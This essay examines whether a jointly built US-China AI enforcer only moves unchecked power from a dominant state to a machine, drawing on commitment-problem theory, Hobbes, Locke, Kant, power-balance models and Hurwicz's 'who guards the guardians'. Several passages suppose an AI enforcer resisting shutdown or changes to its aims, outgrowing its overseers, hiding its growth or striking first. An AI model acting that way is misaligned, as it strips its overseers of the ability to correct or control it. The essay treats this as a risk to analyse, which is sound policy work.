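# Whether a jointly built AI enforcer only relocates the problem of unchecked power

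## What a jointly built enforcer is and why rivals would want one

A joint enforcer is an AI system, together with the force it commands, that rival powers build together to hold all of them to an agreement. The parties to the agreement are usually states, and in most writing on the subject they are the United States and China. No such system exists. The idea comes from researchers who study how very capable AI could affect relations between great powers. It addresses a problem much older than AI, which is that sovereign states have no higher authority to make them keep the treaties they sign.

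### A deal that both sides want and neither can promise to keep

Suppose two states, A and B, both expect AI to open up far more resources than anyone controls today. Neither knows which will lead. Each prefers a guaranteed half to a gamble on everything or nothing, so they agree on an even split. Some years later, A pulls ahead. A can now take nearly all of the resources by breaking the deal, and B is too weak to resist and has no stronger body to appeal to. B can foresee this risk when the deal is made, so it may refuse to sign, or attack early while it still has a chance. Both states then end up in a war that they like less than the split.

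Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a deal that all sides prefer fails because one side will later be able to profit from breaking it and cannot bind itself now. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, tried to explain why states fight even though war is destructive and some settlement should always leave both sides better off. One explanation is that they know too little about each other's strength and have reasons to bluff. But in Fearon's account, a commitment problem can prevent a settlement even when states know each other's power and motives perfectly.

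Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without an effective sheriff, neither has reason to believe the other's promises. Repeated dealings help in ordinary trade because a cheated partner can refuse the next deal, but they do not help here because a gunslinger who trusts the wrong man is killed.

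Between states, the same logic can lead to preventive war. Fearon's model, with some illustrative numbers, shows how strong the incentive is. Two states, A and B, dispute resources worth 1 unit a year. Each values next year nine tenths as much as this year, so holding all the resources permanently is worth 10 units. If they fought today, each would have a one-half chance of winning, and the winner would keep everything. Next year, A would be certain to win.

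If B fights now, it can expect 5, minus its losses from the war. If B waits, the most A can offer is all of this year's resources, worth 1, because from next year on A will take everything and has no way to promise otherwise. So B does better by attacking unless its losses from the war would exceed 4, two fifths of everything at stake. An even split that somebody could guarantee would give each side 5 without a war. As Fearon points out, a declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger.

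The danger comes from the size and speed of the shift. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found that large, rapid changes in the distribution of power underlie preventive wars, first strikes, and conflicts over assets that affect future bargaining power. Advanced AI looks like such an asset, and a race to build it could shift power faster than the growth of armies and economies usually does.

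### What a decisive lead does to promises

The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that its holder could overcome all others together. Whether AI could give anyone such a lead is an open question. Patell and Guest (2026) are doubtful in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, because the holder would have to reduce the harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could bear, and this would require meeting many demanding technical conditions. But the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives odds above 50% that a state would gain a decisive advantage if it alone developed superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work).

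Rivals can act without settling this question. A government that only suspects it will soon lose its independence permanently may think a preventive strike is worth the risk. But Patell and Guest stress that uncertainty can also discourage a strike, because a rival that doubts the advantage is possible, or doubts that the United States would abuse it, needs much less reassurance to refrain from attacking. The case for something as drastic as a joint enforcer is therefore strongest if decisive advantages are possible and close, and much weaker if they are not.

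The leader's promise to behave may not reassure its rivals, even if it stakes its reputation on the promise. Reputation matters when states expect to deal with each other again, because they can punish a cheat by trading less or refusing the next alliance. A state with a decisive strategic advantage may no longer need their trade or alliances. Making sacrifices in advance doesn't prove a state is honest either. Any state on its way to dominance wants its rivals to leave it alone in the meantime, and one that plans to exploit its lead has more to gain from this, so it will be at least as willing to make the sacrifice. Patell and Guest add that even a sincere leader can't escape doubts about its future intentions, because governments change and so do the people in them. B may believe A's president today and still doubt what A will want once it can easily dominate others.

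*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of dangers that arise when several AI systems or their owners interact, defines a commitment as an actor binding itself so that going back on its word is either impossible or would leave it significantly worse off. An actor with a decisive advantage loses little by going back on its word. It can therefore commit itself only if a breach is impossible or if someone can still penalize it, as a joint enforcer would.

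### Detecting, judging, punishing

Holding a state to an agreement involves three tasks that people often group together as "enforcement". Someone has to detect what happened, for instance that a party has been training a forbidden AI system in a hidden data centre. Someone has to judge whether it counts as a breach. And someone has to punish or undo the breach, so that whoever tried it ends up worse off for having done so.

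Most work on AI treaties deals with detecting violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers ways for the United States and China to detect each other's covert violations, but does not cover enforcement. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would create a governing council, but its first members are the United States and China, each of which also checks compliance by its own means. If one of them broke the treaty and won decisively by doing so, the other would have excellent evidence of the violation but no way to act on it.

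Judging is a more consequential part of the enforcer's job than it sounds. Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposes a superintelligent system whose main duty is to keep the peace between countries, and asks what it should do about a Chinese move against Taiwan. The parties might write an explicit exception into the rules, which Neyman would regret but thinks may be necessary to get China's consent. But they cannot foresee every such case, and whoever decides the unforeseen ones will partly decide what the parties agreed to.

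A joint enforcer does all of this work, whereas an inspectorate can report a breach but must rely on others to act. The enforcer also differs from other joint AI projects. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two countries pool their best researchers and funds in one laboratory and divide the computing power for running its models roughly equally. The proposal starts from the same problem with promises, since if each side only pledged to share its best model, either could secretly build a better one and share the inferior version. The laboratory is meant to remove that temptation by staying ahead of anything either country could build alone. However, it would command no force and could not stop a country from leaving.

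### An impartial military run by AI

The clearest recent proposal for an actual enforcer takes up only a few sentences. It appears in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay that Fin Moorhouse wrote for Forethought, a research group concerned with how the world might handle a rapid transition to very capable AI. The essay is about deals that people can strike only while the outcome of that transition is still uncertain, and much of it concerns bargains between private individuals. For great powers it argues, with worked numbers, that both sides would gain by agreeing to share future resources before they know who will come out ahead. It then runs through several ways to make such a deal stick, most of which need no enforcer. One does. The United States and China could jointly create an impartial military, strong enough to deter either from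 breaking the deal, under the control of AI systems bound to enforce the terms. (Wei Dai had sketched a relative of the idea in 2008, with AIs instead of states as the builders.)

The proposal would have the AI systems enforce the terms "and otherwise maintain order". Maintaining order is a broader job than enforcing a treaty on the division of resources, which would leave most of politics alone. A mandate to maintain order could extend to almost anything.

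Forethought argues that nobody has built a world police because rivals would fight to control it. An enforcer has to be powerful to be credible, and if it is that powerful, "capturing or influencing it becomes the highest-stakes game in town". An international army of human soldiers would have generals and officers with loyalties and families in their home countries, and it would depend on others to approve its budget. Each party would try to place its own people in the army, bribe or threaten the others, and take control of the chain of command before its rival did. A weaker army would be less worth capturing, but it could not stop a great power, which was the reason for having it.

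Moorhouse thinks AI might break this link between strength and capture, because the parties would design the controlling systems together, and the motivations of those systems "could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify". If the motivations are tamper-proof, a party cannot seize the enforcer later by rewriting them, and if they are easy to verify, a party cannot build in a hidden loyalty at the start without the other noticing. With both properties, the parties could check the enforcer's intentions before arming it, which has never been possible with a human army.

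That is a real argument, but it depends heavily on the words "in principle". AI researchers call a system aligned when its goals match what its builders agreed on, in new situations as well as in tests. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for a very capable system. Patell and Guest describe even the narrower task of making AI systems reliably refuse certain requests as an unsolved technical problem. Neyman assumes a world in which people have basically figured alignment out. Moorhouse ends up unsure whether such a deal could be enforced at all, though "more hopeful than not", and suspects that human leaders might find the most promising AI mechanisms too strange or untested to accept.

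Also, the capture argument addresses only the risk that people will take over the enforcer and use it for their own ends. An AI that nobody can bribe or reprogram could still have goals slightly different from those the parties meant to give it, and its resistance to tampering would then make that problem worse.

### What the parties would have to hand over

Actual diplomacy is a long way from creating a joint enforcer. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments will use the dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and will also open a channel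 for communicating about AI incidents. Both measures are useful, but neither gives anyone power over either government.

A joint enforcer would need a great deal of power over both parties, starting with military force. How much force it needs depends on how unequal the parties have become. While they are roughly equal, a modest force might be enough, because the side that kept the deal would fight alongside the enforcer and together they could overpower the other side. Once one party nears a decisive strategic advantage, its rival's help adds little, so the enforcer must either outmatch the leader on its own or prevent either party from gaining such a lead.

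Neyman's proposal takes the second course and ends up with the first as well. The night watchman would block the training of competing superintelligences, or audit them closely enough to be sure they could not interfere with it. Countries will still want better AI, so the night watchman would also keep improving itself so it could safely allow them more capable systems over time. Neyman would have the founding powers supply its initial forces, and suggests letting it earn more resources in the world economy. The parties would give up control over the pace of their own AI development to a system that always remains more capable than theirs.

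The rivals would also have to let the enforcer watch them. Troops massing at a border are easy to see, but a secret weapons programme or a small team with a dangerous virus is harder to detect. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) examines this requirement in the settlement of other star systems, where every colony would carry an AI guardian with a decisive advantage over the colonists. The guardian would probably have to monitor every large industrial facility and check what people were doing with their computing power. The essay says that no government today should be trusted with this kind of surveillance, and it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the guardian would enforce only its narrow code.

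Rivals may find it hardest to give up the power to shut the enforcer down. If one rival could do so alone, it could wait until it was ahead, shut the enforcer down, and take everything, leaving the other as unprotected as before. Neyman's system would therefore prevent any attempt to switch it off or change its aims, except through procedures the parties agreed on when they created it. Changing its duties or retiring it would take a consensus of the major powers. A state that came to regret the arrangement would have to persuade the others, and until it did, the enforcer would resist that state's attempts to change it or shut it down.

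The relocation objection is that an enforcer strong enough to hold every party to the agreement is itself a power that no party can stop, correct or punish. Building it would move unchecked power from the state that would otherwise have won to the machine, without reducing that power.

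## The relocation objection, premise by premise

Written out as an argument, the relocation objection has four premises and a conclusion.

1. To bind a party, the enforcer must be able to overcome it.
2. The parties cannot compel something that can overcome every one of them.
3. Something that nobody can compel will keep the terms only if it wants to.
4. Nobody can enforce what it wants.

So the parties have exchanged one unchecked power for another.

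"Wants" here means whatever the enforcer's goals lead it to do, and implies nothing about feelings. The fourth premise applies after the parties have armed the enforcer. While building it, they can shape and test its goals, and one of the main replies to the objection relies on that. But if the goals turn out to be wrong later, no court or army can change them.

The first premise fits the existing proposals fairly well. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman imagines Russia preparing to invade Poland. The night-watchman AI warns the Russian government that the invasion will fail because the AI is far more powerful. If Russia attacks anyway, the AI destroys Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. Neyman expects keeping the peace to be fairly easy for the most capable AI in the world. Someone pressing the objection can agree with all of this, because a system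 strong enough to stop Russia so easily could also defeat Russia, Poland and everyone else if it ever pursued a goal other than peace.

But the argument has a gap at the words "every one of them". To bind the parties, an enforcer needs enough power to stop any one of them that breaks the agreement. It needs much more power to escape their control, because it has to be able to defeat all of them at once. Two police officers can arrest any one person in a crowd, but the whole crowd can still overpower them. The objection depends on it being impossible in practice to keep an enforcer's power between these two levels.

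### What Hobbes, Locke and Kant concluded

The objection is much older than AI. Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people can escape a war of all against all only by giving their combined strength to one ruler or assembly, the sovereign. Anyone who thinks the sovereign too powerful and tries to weaken it "must subject himself to the power that can limit it", and that power would have to be greater. Hobbes also held that the sovereign's own laws do not bind it, since "he that is bound to himself only is not bound" and the sovereign can repeal its laws whenever it likes.

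Hobbes also thought that a contract between the sovereign and its subjects would be useless. If some subjects say the sovereign has broken the contract and others disagree, there is no judge to settle the dispute, and they return to fighting. A treaty with a joint enforcer has the same problem. China might say that one of the enforcer's decisions broke the treaty, while the United States, which had gained from the decision, defended it. No other body would be strong enough to enforce a ruling.

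So Hobbes would probably have granted all four premises. He accepted the unlimited sovereign anyway, because he thought the alternative, perpetual war, was much worse. He also gave a reason to expect tolerable treatment: a king cannot be rich or secure if his subjects are poor and weak, so his private interest largely coincides with theirs. This challenges the third premise, since a ruler whom nobody can compel might still keep the terms out of self-interest. But the argument applies poorly to an AI enforcer that earns its own income and maintains its own machines, because it could do well while the parties did badly.

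John Locke rejected the bargain a generation later, in the *Second Treatise of Government*. He described people who leave the state of nature by putting everyone under the law except one man, who keeps all his old freedom and gains the power to use it without punishment. Such people guard against polecats and foxes but are "content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions". He also thought it much worse to be exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others than to that of 100,000 separate men. The commander's intentions may be no better than anyone else's, and his force is 100,000 times greater.

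Locke's alternative was a government that holds its power in trust, while the people keep the right to remove it if it betrays them. The parties to a joint enforcer could keep the same right, but it would be useful only if they could still gather enough force to remove the enforcer.

Kant (1784), in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*, reached a third conclusion, that the problem cannot be completely solved but humanity still has to work on it. People need someone to make them obey laws that they would each like to escape, but "the master is himself an animal, and needs a master". Kant ruled out a complete solution because human beings are crooked wood from which nobody can build anything perfectly straight. He regarded the problem as the hardest humanity faces and the last it will solve. He extended it to states, and expected war and the cost of armaments to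 push them eventually into a league with a "united power" acting under common laws.

Kant's reasoning depends on the master coming from the human race. An AI enforcer would be the first serious candidate that does not, which partly explains the interest in building one. But people would still build and train it, and they cannot yet guarantee what goals it would end up with. It might be less flawed than a human master, or flawed in some unfamiliar way. Simply putting a master over the enforcer would not help, since that master would need one too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz later asked whether such a series has to go on for ever.

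The three philosophers disagree partly about values and partly about the factual question of whether the governed can keep enough force to overrule whoever governs them. Locke's alternative requires that they can. Hobbes called it absurd to suggest that a king might be stronger than each of his subjects but weaker than all of them together. He thought subjects could act as one body only through the sovereign who represents them, and that without a sovereign they were just separate people with separate opinions.

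This may be right about a crowd, but it is less convincing about two states, because each has its own government and army and they can plan a joint operation without asking the enforcer to represent them.

### How strong an enforcer has to be

For example, suppose power is a single number, allies can add their numbers, and the larger total always wins. Party A has 50, party B has 40, and the enforcer E has 15.

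If A attacks B, the enforcer joins B and they have 55 against A's 50. If B attacks A, the enforcer joins A and they have 65 against B's 40. Either aggressor loses, which is what the parties wanted. But if the enforcer misbehaves, A and B together have 90 against its 15 and can easily overrule it.

In this example the first two premises are both false. The enforcer binds A even though it is much weaker than A, because it only has to tip the balance. A and B can also compel the enforcer if they act together. Hobbes gives a precedent in Sparta, where the kings led the armies but officials called ephors could limit them. He concluded that the ephors were sovereign, not the kings. By the same reasoning, A and B would jointly be sovereign and the enforcer would be their servant.

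More generally, with A at least as strong as B, the enforcer has to satisfy two conditions. It must be stronger than the gap between the parties, or it cannot save B from A. It must also be weaker than the two combined, or they cannot overrule it:

A − B < E < A + B

The width of this window is (A + B) − (A − B), or 2B, twice the power of the weaker party. With 50 and 40 it runs from 10 to 90, so the parties could misjudge the enforcer's strength quite badly and it would still fall inside the window. They might prefer an enforcer that can defeat either of them without the victim's help, which would need more than A's 50. The window would then run from 50 to 90, half as wide but still with comfortable room for error.

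Now suppose A has 100 and B has 1. The window runs from 99 to 101. An enforcer with 98 cannot protect B, and one with 102 can defeat A and B together. Nobody can measure military or technological power to within 1%, so in practice the parties would have to choose between an enforcer too weak to bind A and one too strong for them to control. Even an enforcer inside the window would face little risk of being overruled, since A would have to supply almost all the power needed to do it.

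On these assumptions, the relocation objection is weak when the parties are nearly equal and strong when one is much stronger than the other. The weaker side's strength depends on how much force it can bring together, which may be more than any one weak state has. If ten states with 8 each fight as one against a state with 100, they form a "party B" of 80, and the window runs from 20 to 180. If each can expect to face the stronger state alone, the window nearly closes again.

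However, near-equals who expect to stay that way need an enforcer least. The commitment problem comes from shifts in power, which also move the window. If A grows from 50 to 55 while B stays at 40, the enforcer of 15 can only bring B level with A, and it can no longer protect B if A grows any further.

The parties could build a larger enforcer at the start. One with 80 would still be inside today's window and could protect B until A reached 120. They could also let a small enforcer act early, before A became stronger than the enforcer and B combined. But the enforcer would then be deciding how strong each party may become, which is a great deal of authority even if it has little force. During the Cold War, Thomas Schelling worked on the similar problem of how large an international armed force should be.

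The first premise is too strong for another reason. An enforcer doesn't have to defeat a party if it can make cheating unprofitable. In the numbers from Fearon's model, A gains 5 units by taking everything instead of keeping to an even split. An enforcer that could reliably destroy more than 5 units of A's winnings would remove the incentive, even if it could never conquer A. Neyman goes further and considers a night watchman that would keep the peace by diplomacy alone if countries refused to give it weapons. Methods like these can work on a state that still has something to lose, but they are least reliable against one with a decisive strategic advantage, which is the main case the enforcer is meant to handle.

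### Where simple addition fails

If E is in the window, any two of the three actors can defeat the third. So the enforcer and B can stop A, and A and B can overrule the enforcer, but the enforcer and A can also defeat B, with 65 against 40 in the original numbers. No choice of E in the window prevents this, because A can match B without any help.

B can therefore check the enforcer only if A joins in, and A likewise needs B. Suppose the enforcer has 60 and starts to overlook A's violations. B has 40 and cannot discipline it alone. A benefits from the favouritism, so it has no reason to help B, and it can protect the enforcer just by staying out. The joint check works best against abuses that hurt both parties, so an enforcer that wanted to escape control would do well to avoid those.

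*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models a junta of three people who share power and can attack each other alone or in pairs. Nobody can make a binding promise about what they will do after the current fight, and the losers drop out with nothing. The paper builds on an earlier model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin in which the larger side always wins, as in the illustration above. In that earlier model, any two could remove the third, but the trio can be stable because the weaker of the two expects the stronger to turn on it next and so refuses to take part.

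Applied to the joint enforcer, this result favors peace but weakens the parties' control over the enforcer. B would refuse to help A remove the enforcer, because A would then be free to turn on B, which is the danger that made B want an enforcer. Together the parties are strong enough to overrule the enforcer, but the weaker one may tolerate considerable abuse from it before agreeing to do so.

Polborn and Polborn change the earlier model by making the outcomes of fights uncertain. If the attackers have total power a and the defenders have total power d, the attackers win with probability a^α/(a^α + d^α). The larger α is, the more reliably the stronger side wins. With α = 1, the attackers' chance of winning equals their share of the two sides' combined power, and with a very large α the stronger side almost always wins.

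Setting A = 50, B = 40 and α = 2 in this formula, with α chosen only for illustration, shows what the simple window leaves out.

| Power of the enforcer | Chance that A defeats B and the enforcer | Chance that A and B defeat the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 45% | 97% |
| 40 | 28% | 84% |
| 60 | 20% | 69% |
| 85 | 14% | 53% |

All four enforcers lie inside the window, but some are much better than others. The enforcer of 15 is easy to overrule but barely deters A, because A would be giving up a guaranteed half for a 45% chance at everything. The enforcer of 85 deters A well, but an attempt to overrule it has close to even odds. The parties have to trade protection from each other against protection from the enforcer. When A has 100 and B has 1, an enforcer of 100 does neither job well, because A's attempt to take everything and an attempt to overrule the enforcer each have about a one-half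 chance of success.

*Power Consolidation* also complicates the idea that near-equality is safe. For most values of α, every initial division of power among the three is unstable. Stable divisions exist only when all three differ substantially in power and α is neither too high nor too low. The closer the three are to equal, the wider the range of conditions under which two of them gain by attacking the third. Near-equality between A and B keeps the window wide, but if the enforcer were about as powerful as they are, two of the three would have a strong incentive to attack the third.

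When α is high, an attack by one actor can also draw in another. The middle actor attacks the strongest, and the weakest, which would have preferred peace, joins the attacker because it does not want to face the strongest alone. With the original numbers, B would attack A, and the enforcer of 15 would side with B, the aggressor. Sometimes the third actor stays out, as Polborn and Polborn illustrate with the Second Triumvirate in Rome. Octavian moved against Lepidus, the weakest of the three rulers, in 36 BC, and Mark Antony did not intervene. Octavian then defeated Antony.

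These results need some discounting. Polborn and Polborn wrote about power struggles inside a regime and did not mean their model to settle questions about war between states. The model leaves out the destruction that fighting causes, which makes attacks look more attractive than they are. It also assumes that all three actors care only about their own share of power, whereas a joint enforcer is meant to have different aims. An enforcer that wanted to keep the terms would defend A against B's attack and ignore A's offers of an alliance. The model is therefore most useful for showing what happens if the enforcer turns out to want power for itself.

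Even if the enforcer is merely incompetent and the parties succeed in removing it, they would bring back the commitment problem that they built it to solve. In the model, two actors left alone are unstable for every value of α except exactly 1. With α = 2, for example, A holds 56% of A and B's combined power but would win a fight 61% of the time, so it gains on average by attacking.

Adding the allies' strengths together also assumes that they fight at the same time. An enforcer with a strength of 60 would lose to A (50) and B (40) together, but it could attack A without warning, win, and then face B alone. It would need to keep enough strength after the first fight to beat B, which surprise makes more likely. The parties would find it hard to prepare a joint response in secret if the enforcer was already watching their armies and data centres to check compliance. Hobbes wrote that people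 in a crowd who cannot agree how to use their strength "reduce their strength by mutual opposition to nothing", and this starts to apply to states after all.

Surprise can also work against the enforcer. A weak one, like the enforcer of 15, is an obvious first target for a party planning to break the agreement. If A destroyed it in a surprise attack, B would face A's 50 alone. The parties therefore have a reason to want an enforcer that can survive a first strike, but such an enforcer is also harder for them to switch off by force.

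A small state with nuclear weapons on submarines might have no chance of defeating a great power and still be able to destroy several of its cities. The capacity to hurt depends less on relative strength than the capacity to win does, so B's position at 100 against 1 is less hopeless than the ratio suggests. It is much less clear whether threats of retaliation would restrain an AI enforcer. It has no cities or population to lose, but it does have computers, factories and power supplies. A threat to destroy these works only if the enforcer cannot protect or replace them and its goals give it a reason to keep them.

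The illustration holds the enforcer's power fixed, which is its most serious problem. If E starts at 15 and grows by 30% a year while the parties grow by 5%, it overtakes A, the stronger party, in the sixth year. In the ninth year it overtakes A and B combined, and after that they cannot overrule it even together. The growth rates are invented, but some growth is hard to avoid, because an enforcer whose power stayed fixed while the parties built better AI would fall below the bottom of the window and could no longer protect anyone.

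The parties would then have a commitment problem with the enforcer. It cannot bind itself now to obey them once it is stronger, just as a rising state cannot bind itself to respect a declining one. If they doubt its intentions, their last good chance to attack comes before the ninth year, and by then it may not have done anything wrong. An enforcer that expected an attack would have a reason to hide how fast it was growing, or to strike first. It might have that reason even if it wanted only to keep the terms, since it couldn't keep them after the parties had destroyed it.

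The leading proposals are not designed to stay in the window. Neyman's night watchman would always stay ahead of the parties. Forethought wants the guardians of other star systems to be "unchallengeable" and to enforce their narrow code with perfect reliability. An enforcer that its subjects could overrule would not meet those requirements, so the second premise is true of these designs. The window shows that a joint enforcer does not have to be an unchecked power in every situation, but the window is hardest to stay inside when rapid growth in AI makes an enforcer most desirable.

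### Three meanings of "only relocates"

People who say that a joint enforcer "only relocates" the problem could mean that the unchecked power still exists, that it is now more concentrated, or that the parties have gained nothing. These claims are easy to confuse, and each needs different evidence.

Whether unchecked power still exists depends on the enforcer's strength and on how well the parties can cooperate against it. The claim that it does is true if the enforcer can defeat both A and B, or if one of them will always protect it, and false if A and B can and would overrule it. For something like Neyman's night watchman, the claim is true by design. But it only describes what the enforcer could do, not what it is likely to do.

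Whether the enforcer concentrates power depends on its size and on what would happen without it. In the original example, A starts with 56% of the total power. Adding an enforcer of 15 reduces A's share to 48%, so power is more spread out. An enforcer of 200 would hold 69% of the total and could defeat everyone else, which is the change Locke warned about. But if A was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage anyway, a single actor would hold that much power either way, and the enforcer would only change which one. Rivals who expect to stay balanced therefore lose much more by building an enforcer this powerful than rivals who expect one of them to win outright.

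Only the claim that nothing has been gained would defeat the proposal, and it does not follow from either of the other claims. Hobbes accepted that the sovereign's power was unlimited and concentrated, but still thought that people gained enormously by creating a sovereign. For Forethought, support for unchallengeable guardians depends on guarantees about what they will enforce. Someone who takes this view would ask whether the enforcer is less likely to abuse its position than the state that would otherwise have won, and how much war the agreement would prevent, rather than whether the parties could overpower the enforcer. Both are matters of degree, and the four premises contain no estimate of either.

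## The regress of guardians and three ways it can end

Nearly 2,000 years ago, the Roman poet Juvenal wrote about husbands who set guards over wives they did not trust. He trusted the guards no more than the wives, and asked who would guard the guards. The same question comes up wherever people enforce rules. *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians* (2026) gives the example of fisheries, which appoint monitors to prevent overfishing and then have to worry that the monitors will take bribes to ignore it.

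Plato was much less worried about this some five centuries before Juvenal. In the *Republic*, Socrates says that the guardians of the city must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that "it would be absurd that a guardian should need a guard". Leonid Hurwicz set Glaucon's remark beside Juvenal's in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). His prize was for mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result.

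If guardians need guards, they form an endless series, like Kant's masters. Hurwicz observed that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". One guard can watch several others, which reduces the number needed, but eventually the guards run out of capacity.

A joint enforcer would stand at the top of a series of guardians. The objection that it only relocates unchecked power therefore depends partly on whether such a series can end safely, and on what that would require.

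### The legal game and the true game

Hurwicz began by separating the rules of a game from how the players feel about its outcome. The rules specify the moves open to each player and the physical result of every combination of moves. In an election, that result is who takes office, not how much each voter likes it. Legislators can change the rules but can't directly control what people want.

Legal strategies are the moves that the rules permit, but people can also use illegal strategies, such as lying on a form or bribing an inspector. Hurwicz called the game that includes both the true game. Lawmakers want people to use only legal strategies, but people are always playing the true game, in which illegal strategies have real consequences.

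Enforcement succeeds when players do not gain from illegal moves. A strict version of this condition would require every illegal move to leave a player worse off than some legal move, whatever the other players do. Hurwicz thought this requirement was too strong, because a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by obeying the law when everyone else is breaking it.

Hurwicz disagreed with economists who think that rules need no enforcement if they lead to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Suppose a treaty caps how much computing power two states may use to train AI. Each gets 5 if it trains right at the cap and 4 if it trains less, so training at the cap is a Nash equilibrium of the legal game. But a state that secretly trains far above the cap gets 8. The equilibrium doesn't prevent this because it was calculated using only legal moves.

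The self-enforcement argument also assumes a working system for gathering information, moving money and making sure that players' choices have the promised results. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, calls it a "heroic dichotomy" to assume that people are selfish within the rules but ethically respect the rules themselves.

The joint enforcer is also a player in the true game. Its legal moves are to detect, judge and punish breaches within its remit, but it can also make illegal moves, such as favouring one party, stretching its remit or taking over. A treaty that makes compliance best for both parties as long as the enforcer does its job solves only the legal game.

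### Where Hurwicz thought the series could stop

Hurwicz pointed out that many rules work fairly well in practice, though Prohibition in the United States never did. No society has an endless supply of guards, so something else must make these rules work.

Sometimes it is a physical device. Spikes at the wrong exit of a car park slash the tyres of anyone who drives out over them, so no attendant is needed. Some tribes in what is now Washington state punished people by leaving them without a boat on an island too far from shore to swim back. Hurwicz thought such devices were perhaps the least important of his answers. They also work only on people who cannot get around them, and a very capable AI might get around a device that its designers thought secure.

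Hurwicz put more weight on intervenors, his term for guardians who value the rules for their own sake and have the means to enforce them. Their ethical standards rule out corruption, and their power, money, charisma or standing lets them discourage it in the guardians below them. Hurwicz thought such people were rare but did exist, and that some judges were among them. If the top guardian is an intervenor, the series can end there. Hurwicz read Glaucon as assuming that all guardians are intervenors.

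The series of guardians can also end without any especially ethical people, as long as citizens act in their ordinary self-interest and elections are free. Suppose the police and their supervisors are corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. Citizens can vote the supervisors out, so the supervisors have a reason to make the police do their jobs. The citizens are at the top of the series, because they can dismiss the supervisors, and also at the bottom, because the police protect them.

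Ambition can also give guardians a reason to enforce the rules. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed part of it further up. Higher judicial officials, who were not elected, set up a sting operation that led to arrests. The operation helped their careers and protected them from blame.

Hurwicz's remaining answer is to arrange the guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so three guards are enough to leave nobody unwatched. Hurwicz says this works if "watching" means successfully making the other person behave honestly. That condition is demanding because guard 1 must be able to punish guard 3's dishonesty as well as see it. Otherwise, being watched gives guard 3 no reason to be honest.

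### Enforcers have their own reasons

Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 prize, examined these ideas in a lecture in Hurwicz's honour, *Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson 2009). He uses the example of chess. Either player could grab the other's king at any moment, but doing so would damage their reputation in the wider game of life. Myerson says that chess still isn't an equilibrium of that larger game. An equilibrium specifies what each player does, so it would have to specify every move on the board, while the rules of chess leave the players free to choose among many moves.

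Myerson therefore suggests a different test, under which a set of rules is enforceable if each player's best move is legal whenever they expect everyone else's moves to be legal. Economists call a set of strategies with this property a curb set, short for "closed under rational behavior". The test is weaker than Hurwicz's strict version, since it does not require people to obey the law in a lawless society.

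Many sets of rules can pass this test in the same society. Anyone could write a new constitution and start acting on it, but others would punish this as treason because they expect everyone else to stand by the old one. Which constitution holds depends on culture and tradition as well as on force.

Treaties face the same difficulty. Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, point out that a law against an act changes what a person gets from doing it only if other people behave differently. The traditional economic approach adds an expected fine to the cost of breaking the law, but somebody has to impose the fine. Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, wrote for ThePrint that this approach assumes police, tax officers and judges will simply do their job.

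In *The Republic of Beliefs*, Basu (2018) adds a third player to a standard two-person dilemma. This player can be read as a police officer who decides whether to fine cheats. Each cell below gives the payoffs, with the officer's last.

| What the two players do | Officer looks away | Officer fines cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| First cheats, second complies | 8, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 1 |
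| Both cheat | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

This game has a lawful equilibrium, in which both players comply and the officer would fine anyone who cheats. It also has a lawless one, in which both players cheat and the officer looks away. The payoffs are the same in both, so the difference comes from what the three expect of each other. Both equilibria pass Myerson's test. The lawful one fails Hurwicz's strict test, because a player who expects the officer to look away gets 8 by cheating and 7 by complying.

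In *Republic of Beliefs*, Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021) tested the idea with an experiment that manipulated participants' beliefs about the legal environment. They found that introducing an anti-corruption law was not enough by itself to produce the desired equilibrium.

The lawful outcome is an equilibrium if all three choose at once, but it fails if the officer chooses after seeing one player cheat. The officer gets 1 for fining the cheat and 2 for looking away, so the officer looks away. A player who foresees this will cheat and get 8. The players cannot deter the officer by threatening a collapse of law and order, because the officer gets 2 in the lawless equilibrium and only 1 in the lawful one. Someone has to give the officer a reason to enforce the law, and that person needs a reason to do so.

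### A monitor who faces trick questions

Rewarding a monitor is difficult if nobody else can see whether the monitor did the work. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) proposes a contract for this case. A 2010 draft introduces the problem with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob will report one without counting. If she pays a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

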